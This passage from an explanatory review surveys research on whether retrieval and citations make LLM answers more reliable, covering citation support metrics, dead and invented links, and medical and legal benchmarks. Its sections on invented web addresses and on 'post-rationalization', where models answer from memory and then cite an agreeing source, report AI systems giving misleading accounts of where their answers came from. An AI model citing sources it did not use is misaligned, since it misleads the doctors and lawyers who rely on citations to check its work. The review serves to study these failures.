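| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming, are small enough to be due to chance. The closed-book rates are so high partly because a model without search has to cite from memory, and a true claim with a bad citation counts against it. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their fact-checker could not open the links it returned.

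The choice of questions and the definition of an error can affect a model's measured error rate more than search does. OpenAI reports that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five subjects, including law. OpenAI's questions resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the grader looked for factual errors. On *HalluHard*'s legal questions, the same model with search had an error rate of 35.6%.

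## Do the citations support the answer?

A citation lets the doctor open the leaflet and check the dose herself, if the link works and the page supports the statement. Even then, the citation may not show where the answer came from.

### What counts as support

The usual standard is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined formally. Let *s* be a statement, *t* the time at which someone interprets it, and *P* the passages that the system gives as its source. The statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

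"According to *P*, *s*",

where *s* has the meaning it has at time *t*.

The statement must make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the evaluator first adds the missing context to get "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports this statement, although the number 25 does not appear in the passage. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much arithmetic and background knowledge to allow.

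Rashkin and colleagues assess whether the cited source supports the answer, and leave the answer's truth and the source's quality to other measures. An answer that gives the dose of taldorine as 40 mg therefore passes if it cites an old leaflet that lists that dose.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for scoring a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of statements about the outside world, including obvious ones, that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

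Suppose a model writes five statements about taldorine with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose is 20 mg. | New leaflet | Yes |
| The maximum was once 40 mg and is now 20 mg. | Old leaflet, new leaflet | Yes, together |
| Patients should take it with food. | Pharmacy guide | Yes |
| It is safe in pregnancy. | Review article | No, the article does not cover pregnancy |
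| It rarely causes dizziness. | Hospital web page | No, the page lists dizziness as common |

The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6. Four of the six citations count as supporting, so precision is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Each leaflet supports only half of the second statement, but both count because the statement needs both.

A system could raise its recall by citing hundreds of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. It could reach a precision of 1 by citing a good source for one sentence and none for the rest. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the two, F₁, which is about 0.63 here. Neither precision nor recall penalizes an answer for leaving out a warning.

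In early 2023, human annotators used these measures to audit four search engines that wrote their own answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, possibly because engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included irrelevant text. Those products are out of date, but the measures are still in use.

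### Links to pages that never existed

A reader can check a citation only if the cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that commercial systems cite. Their software requested each address and counted it as *non-resolving* if it returned an error or did not respond. It then searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and gone offline. If it had no copy, the researchers counted the address as hallucinated.

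They applied this test to answers from ten systems on DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Eight of the systems were language models with a search tool. The other two were *deep research agents*, which search many times and then write a long report.

| System | Never archived | Archived, now offline | All non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
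| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 4.6% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |

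Between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses had apparently never existed. The pooled rate was 10.7% for the two agents and 4.8% for the eight search models, but this is weak evidence about agents in general because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, perhaps because it cites only pages it has opened, though Rao and colleagues could not check this.

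The archive had no copy of any dead link cited by the four OpenAI models with zeros in the table. This suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results, but each model had fewer than 40 dead links.

Rao and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as non-resolving if it blocked automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as hallucinated, so the rates could be somewhat too high or too low.

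The researchers also tested three newer models on ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Across all fields, 8.2% of the links did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare and medicine, the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude may have invented fewer than 17.4% of its links in this field, because these figures include real pages that have since gone offline, and health organizations often move or remove pages when guidance changes.

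GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and Gemini gave 11, but a link from GPT-5.1 was twice as likely not to resolve.

Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues released *urlhealth*, an 83-line program that checks whether a link works and, if the page is missing, whether the archive has a copy. They let the three models use it to check and replace their own links on 435 of the questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

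Those final rates are probably too optimistic. In a fuller breakdown of GPT-5.1's links, the tool classed 1.8% as probably hallucinated. It also could not classify 10% to 20% of the three models' links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from the earlier ExpertQA test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds here, roughly 2% of all links from Claude and GPT-5.1 were dead but undetected.

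The model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live.

### Working links that do not support the claim

A link checker tests only whether a page is online, so it would accept both of taldorine's leaflets, as well as a working link to a page about another drug. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often working links support the claims they are cited for. Fourteen models wrote research reports, software extracted the citations and downloaded the pages, and a language model judged whether each page supported the claim.

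For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem. It checks each citation separately, so the two leaflets in the example above could both fail because neither supports the whole statement alone. It also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation applies only to the last sentence. The language model that judged the citations can also make mistakes, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

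Longer searches made the citations less reliable. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest the models have trouble keeping track of facts from so many pages.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined where such errors enter a report. Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The study compared sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received, and counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

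When MS-Agent summarized one page at a time, 0.9% of the sentences in its summaries had mistakes. Nvidia's AI-Q summarizes all the pages from a search together, and 62% of the sentences in those summaries had mistakes. However, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on an uncited note or dropping a citation.

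Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it original snippets instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. A language model made these judgements as well, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Answering first and citing afterward

Suppose a search returns both the old and new leaflets for taldorine. The model writes a dose of 40 mg from memory, then cites the old leaflet because it gives the same dose. The link works and the leaflet supports the statement, so citation recall and precision are both perfect. But the dose did not come from the leaflet, and the citation does not show that the model ignored the newer one.

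*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. It defines a citation as *faithful* if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Checks based on AIS do not test for causal influence.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere designed for RAG, on real Google queries with five passages each. After the model answered, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone states no fact, so a model that cites sources for their content should not cite the altered passage for it.

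Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages measure how often one model responded to one manipulation, not the share of post-rationalized citations in ordinary use.

The experiment also lacked a control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pointed out. They repeated it with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and calculated

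effect = *P*(cites the passage | phrase added) − *P*(cites the passage | no phrase added).

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. On one dataset, the model cited all 69 such passages somewhere in its answer without the added phrase, and 58 of them after the researchers added it. Because the model cited these passages even without the phrase, the 58 citations are not strong evidence of post-rationalization, and Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such passages needs caution.

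For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead.

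Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words do appear there. They also tested three search agents built from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the test could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 percentage points.

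Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. Answers that gave the false version came from the passages, and answers that gave the original came from the model's memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those answers, about as often as to answers that came from the passages.

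The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when they moved the date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave the date in the passage but added that the source seemed wrong and stated the date it had learned in training. That response would help a doctor because it reveals the conflict.

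Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying which answers the model gave from memory. This was partly a flaw in the checkers, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered dates, which a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, though, the cited passage often agrees with the model's memory, and then even a perfect support checker cannot show whether the model used the passage.

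Some evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They tested only one fairly small model, mostly on simple questions.

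Faithfulness, meaning whether the model based its answer on the source it cites, matters little to a doctor who opens every source and reads it critically. It matters more to the hospital that maintains the system, because if the model answers from memory and cites whichever leaflet agrees, replacing the old leaflet in the index may not change the answer.

### What a closed-book model can offer instead

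A closed-book model can give a confidence score, but this gives the reader nothing to check. It can also write references from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models invented up to 91.4% of such references and misattributed 24% to 46% of the real ones. Current models may do much better, but a recalled reference is still not evidence for the claim until someone finds and reads it.

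Asking a model several times who wrote a recalled reference can help show whether the reference exists. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Agrawal and colleagues in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers but accurate ones for real papers. Consistent answers are therefore some evidence that a paper exists, but not that it supports the claim. A recalled reference can still be a useful lead. If the model names taldorine's old leaflet, a doctor who looks for it on the manufacturer's website may find the new one.

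Training can make recalled references more reliable. Huang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on documents with titles, then on synthetic questions that linked each title to its facts and each fact to its title. When the model cites a source, software restricts it to titles from the collection, so it can't invent one. The synthetic questions raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only adding each title to the end of its document. The model can still choose the wrong title, so the reader has to open the document to check.

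*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes another approach, a system that searches a model's training data for passages that match parts of its answer word for word. It works in real time on trillions of tokens, but only an organization with the model's full training data can run it. A match shows where the same words appear, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the answer.

Because an answer may also paraphrase its source, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026, *DataDignity*) trained a program to rank documents by how well they support an answer. They tested it on nine models that had received further training on a collection of invented encyclopedia articles. On average, the program's top ten results included 52.2% of the right documents, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method, so it missed nearly half even in this controlled setting.

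For taldorine, a successful trace would lead to the old leaflet. If the leaflet is dated, the doctor could see how old the model's information is and look for a newer version.

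## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate?

A citation helps a doctor check an answer but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. The evidence is mixed on whether retrieval makes medical answers more accurate. A 2025 meta-analysis of biomedical studies found a clear average benefit, while a large expert evaluation from the same year found that standard retrieval made answers slightly worse.

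### The average effect

The meta-analysis compared systems that used retrieval with baseline models on clinical tasks. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. If the ratio applied to accuracy, retrieval would raise those odds to 2.33 × 1.35 ≈ 3.15, or about 76% right. A model that is right 90% of the time would reach only about 92%.

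This average combines very different comparisons. One of the studies tested Almanac, a retrieval system for medical questions. According to *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Almanac gave more factual and safer answers than products like ChatGPT and Bing. Those products differ from Almanac in more than retrieval, so retrieval may not explain the whole gain.

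Results also vary between medical topics. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a test on contrast media, the substances that make organs visible on scans, in which retrieval eliminated a model's hallucinations. In another test, on antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, retrieval hardly changed one commercial model's accuracy and made two others less accurate.

### An expert check of every step

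Most earlier studies of medical RAG scored only the final answer or, like the SourceCheckup framework of 2025, looked mainly at the references. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine the whole process, making 80,502 judgements. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half were real questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the biomedical search model MedCPT retrieved 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work.

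Each question came with a list of statements that a good answer must include. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage at all. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the required statements. They supported 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions, whose long case histories make searching harder.

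The models also chose poorly among the passages. On average, about 3.5 of the 16 were relevant. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. Llama also produced 38% of its references from memory, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

The final answers were slightly less accurate with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Small changes in this share can matter because each answer contained about 20 statements. If each statement had an independent 2% chance of being false, about a third of the answers would contain an error.

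GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one, so it could probably have stated most of these facts correctly without retrieval. The passage seems to have mattered more for Llama, whose statements were true 93.8% of the time with a relevant passage and 85.5% with an irrelevant one.

Retrieval affected completeness in a similar way. This table gives the share of required statements that the models included, depending on whether the search found support for them:

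| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not found | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the right passage and the model used it. Otherwise, the model tended to leave out information it would have included without retrieval. Because the passages supported only a third of the required statements, the losses outweighed the gains.

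Some errors occurred when the models used retrieved information from a different context. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because many of the retrieved studies used that as the standard single dose. It had judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal after retrieving a passage with an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the question. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy after the search returned passages about her.

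Both models date from 2024, and the main experiment used only one retriever. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's α was 0.512, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed more about which passages were relevant (0.757). Each expert judged all four answers to a question, which makes comparisons between the answers more reliable, but a change of one or two points is still weak evidence of harm. There is stronger evidence that the search often missed information the answer needed.

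### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. First, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages. Second, they had the model answer from memory and then search with that answer instead of the question. On one set of exam questions, searching this way raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

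Together, the two remedies raised Llama's accuracy above its closed-book score by up to 12.0 percentage points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and by up to 8.2 points on the very difficult MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve significantly on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

These gains are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from six settings for the number of passages. The remedies also account for only part of the gains. On MedMCQA, standard retrieval with 32 passages had already raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.0%, and the remedies raised it further to 64.8%.

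Rewriting could backfire for taldorine, because the model's first answer would give the maximum as 40 mg, and a search for similar text might favor the old leaflet.

### Why the studies disagree

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, testing five open-weight models on ten sets of questions with four search methods and four document collections. They scored answers to open questions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Retrieval from the best collection raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 13.06 to 14.24, and the other models gained less. On multiple-choice questions, the same model averaged 82.8% without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it.

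Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the models use evidence poorly. That may be true, but ROUGE-L can't show it, because an answer that gives a dose of 40 mg instead of 20 mg would get nearly the same score. They also conclude that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval. This holds for multiple-choice questions, where accuracy without retrieval ranged from 75.7% for Mistral-7B to 86.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. On open questions, the five models' scores without retrieval were within 1.3 points of each other, about the same as the largest gain from retrieval.

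The choice of documents explains some of the disagreement between studies. Experts based the BioASQ questions on PubMed articles, and retrieval from PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on them from 21.65 to 27.43. Retrieval from a collection of doctors' replies to patients lowered the score to 19.90. A collection of documents on contrast media has a similar advantage for questions on that subject. The search method seems to matter less. When Kim and colleagues also tried a keyword search and a newer embedding model, no method was best on all five question sets.

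Stronger models have less to gain from retrieval. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of one set of exam questions correctly without help, and standard retrieval lowered its accuracy however many passages it received. Exam questions mostly cover established knowledge that will have appeared many times in a model's training data. Retrieval should help more with new or rare facts. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Web search helped greatly on *HalluHard*'s medical guideline questions, although part of that gain came from better citations.

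Retrieval can make answers to questions from the public worse. Kim and colleagues cite a small 2024 study of consumer questions about eye health, in which retrieval lowered the completeness of answers from 3.47 to 3.27 on a five-point scale. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on health questions from WebMD, where it scored 17.19 without retrieval and no more than 16.28 with any of the four collections. Results on their other consumer questions were mixed, and most of the changes were tiny.

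Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.8% of MedMCQA questions correctly in one of these studies and 80.8% in the other. The studies used different samples of questions, but a 28-point gap probably also reflects differences in how they prompted the model or scored its answers. The gap is much larger than any effect of retrieval either study found.

Most studies also don't show which step failed. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that only 47 had evaluated the search separately. If a system does badly in one of the other 110, a developer can't tell whether to improve the search, the documents or the model.

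### Checking an answer against guidelines

A system can also use retrieval to check an answer it has already written. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this with four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 first answers from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims, and software retrieves five guideline passages for each claim about the guideline. The smaller model then judges whether the passages support the claim, refute it or do neither. GPT-5.4 rewrites any refuted claims, and the cycle runs up to three times.

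The researchers ran 160 questions three times with each of four search setups, which produced 1,920 final answers. The first round of checking refuted 606 claims, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand:

| What the review found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 |
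| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only the first group, 47% of the total, counted as true hallucinations. An old dose like taldorine's 40 mg would fall into the last group, so a warning about it would count as a false alarm, even though a doctor would find it very useful. If we count both the first and last groups as errors, the share rises to 53%.

After correction, only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error that the checker still flagged. The share with any error is probably much higher, because this figure leaves out errors that the checker accepted. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the researchers used this review to estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 wrong claims (range 95 to 963), or nearly one for every four answers. All five errors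 that the physician found were close to the correct answer. For example, two answers put a heart-rate threshold at 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

The rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. In some cases, the checker marked a correct claim as wrong, and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a false one.

Three runs of the check together caught 71% to 80% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the review confirmed, while a single run caught 36% to 41%. The real detection rates are lower, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged. Each run cost less than two cents per answer. Restricting the search to the relevant section of the relevant guideline gave the best results, but it requires knowing which section applies.

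Masimov and colleagues did not test a version that retrieved passages before answering, so their results do not show which order works better.

### Products that clinicians use

OpenEvidence, one of the best-known retrieval products for clinicians, summarizes medical literature. In July 2025, the company reported that 65,000 verified US clinicians were joining each month, according to *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026). This figure measures use, not accuracy.

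Independent evaluations are small. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with seven other products, including Consensus, Elicit and Scite. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 12 clinical questions and then to list the key medical concepts in the products' answers. With advice from information scientists, they divided these concepts into critical and less important ones and used them to compare the products.

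This method can detect when one product omits something another includes, but it will miss a warning that all eight products omit. It measures which concepts an answer contains, so it can't provide an error rate that a hospital could use to choose a product. Without a closed-book version of each product, the comparison also can't show how much retrieval contributes.

Lozano and colleagues compared a retrieval system with human experts. Ten headache specialists each wrote a short summary answering one clinical question. The system, which searched PubMed abstracts, answered the same questions using Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The specialists then scored summaries on other questions without knowing who or what had written them:

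| Author | Correctness, out of 10 | Completeness, out of 10 | Usefulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

The specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, although each comparison also included three AI summaries. The differences between Sonnet and the specialists were not statistically significant, but 50 comparisons are too few to show that the two are equally good. The gap in usefulness came close to significance (*p* = 0.057). Reviewers said they valued good references, clinical experience and details such as medication doses.

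Little is known about how these systems perform in actual care. Of the 157 studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 140 tested systems only offline, and just 45 included a formal safety evaluation.

### When the right answer is not on the list

If the search misses taldorine's new leaflet, the model should detect that it lacks the right answer. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this problem without retrieval in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* They gave decision models and ordinary language models 2,382 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, then replaced each correct option with "none of the above". The models had to choose without writing out any reasoning. In a separate test on a slightly larger set, the researchers kept the correct option and added an option to abstain.

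| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Accuracy with "none of the above" in its place | Abstained when offered the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3-27B, a decision model | 82.5% | 67.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 82.3% | 65.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 68.4% | 2.3% |
| Jev-1.14, a decision model | 77.7% | 66.3% | 4.4% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model | 72.1% | 51.1% | 1.7% |

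Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models and versions tested. A lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain the drop, because Jev-1.14 recognized that the answer was missing in only 71% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The study did not allow reasoning, which might improve these results.

The option to abstain made little difference. Jev-1.14 declined 4.4% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites other work in which medical models often answered even when they could abstain. It also points out that such tests don't cover the next step, which in a clinic might be to ask the patient for more information or refer the case to a specialist.

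Du and colleagues had more success with probability thresholds. Jev normally compares all the options at once. At a threshold of 0.9, this method accepted about 40% of answers across 15 medical datasets, and about 80% of those were right. In the alternative method, Jev judges each option separately as right or wrong, and software divides each "yes" probability by their sum. Depending on Jev's version, this method accepted 19% to 25% of answers at the same threshold, and 90% to 97% of those were right.

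Much of that improvement came from accepting fewer answers. When both methods accepted the most confident 25%, their accuracy differed by less than 3 points. Most of the answers the alternative method accepted at 0.9 also came from two datasets, on which Jev was already very accurate. For D3-27B, separate judgements made the selection worse, so a hospital would have to test each model.

Dividing by the sum can also hide the fact that the right answer isn't among the options. Suppose a hospital's form offers 10, 40 and 80 mg for taldorine because someone wrote it before the dose changed. A model that has learned the new maximum of 20 mg might give these options "yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.01. The low numbers are a sign that none of the options is right. After the division, 40 mg has a probability of 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, which reaches the threshold.

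## Do legal research tools built on retrieval make fewer errors?

A legal answer has to rest on particular statutes and court decisions, so finding the right documents should matter more in legal research than on medical exam questions. Retrieval helps a great deal. In one 2026 comparison, the best model answered 43% of legal research questions fully correctly with search tools and 9% without them. But more than half of its answers with search were still not fully correct, and many of the errors that remain are harder to notice than an invented case because the sources are real.

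### Closed-book models and the first commercial tools

In 2024 Dahl and colleagues tested closed-book models on questions about American case law. According to *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), error rates varied between courts and time periods, and the models accepted false premises and often failed to recognize their own errors.

One task gave a model only a case's citation and year and asked for the main holding, the legal point the court decided. A citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives only a volume and page number in a series of reports, so the model has to remember which case it refers to. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of these answers against the legal database Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as correct. The 300 may not be a representative sample, so 42 out of 300 isn't an overall accuracy rate. The original labels came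 from comparing two of the model's outputs, so an error that appeared in both would have passed.

Following a preregistered plan, Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial tools that retrieve documents before answering. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, the tools gave incorrect or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, with Lexis+ AI at the low end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at the high end. Retrieval had reduced errors but not eliminated them. These products have changed since, so the rates may not apply to current versions.

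### The same models with and without tools

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, released between February and June 2026, on 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, each with a reference answer and a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. Each model answered every question both with and without tools. The tools let it search the web and a database of court opinions, open documents, and consult what it had already collected. Without tools, it answered in a single reply.

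An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and its links led to the authorities it cited. This is a demanding standard. If a question has nine criteria and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all nine only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues therefore also report partial credit, the share of the available points that the answers earned. Here are five of the thirteen models:

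| Model | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, tools | Partial credit, no tools | Partial credit, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 38.5% | 58.0% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 30.8% | 60.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest model with tools, gave more fully correct answers than the strongest model without them. This comparison probably overstates how much retrieval improves legal reasoning, because the criteria require citations to particular authorities and a single bad link fails the whole answer. A model without tools can therefore state the law correctly and still fail. The models with tools could also work for up to three hours, while the others had one reply.

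More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and answered 15.5% of questions fully correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. The stronger models tended to read and verify authorities instead of repeatedly searching for new ones.

About 41% of the failures were serious, missing at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. The models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them conflicting. On average, they got 20.4% of these fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the others.

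Questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average, at 28.7%. That is encouraging, since outdated law poses the same kind of problem as taldorine's old dose. However, when the law might change, the question gave the date for which the answer had to hold, which may have prompted the models to check. Clients usually don't include such a date in their questions.

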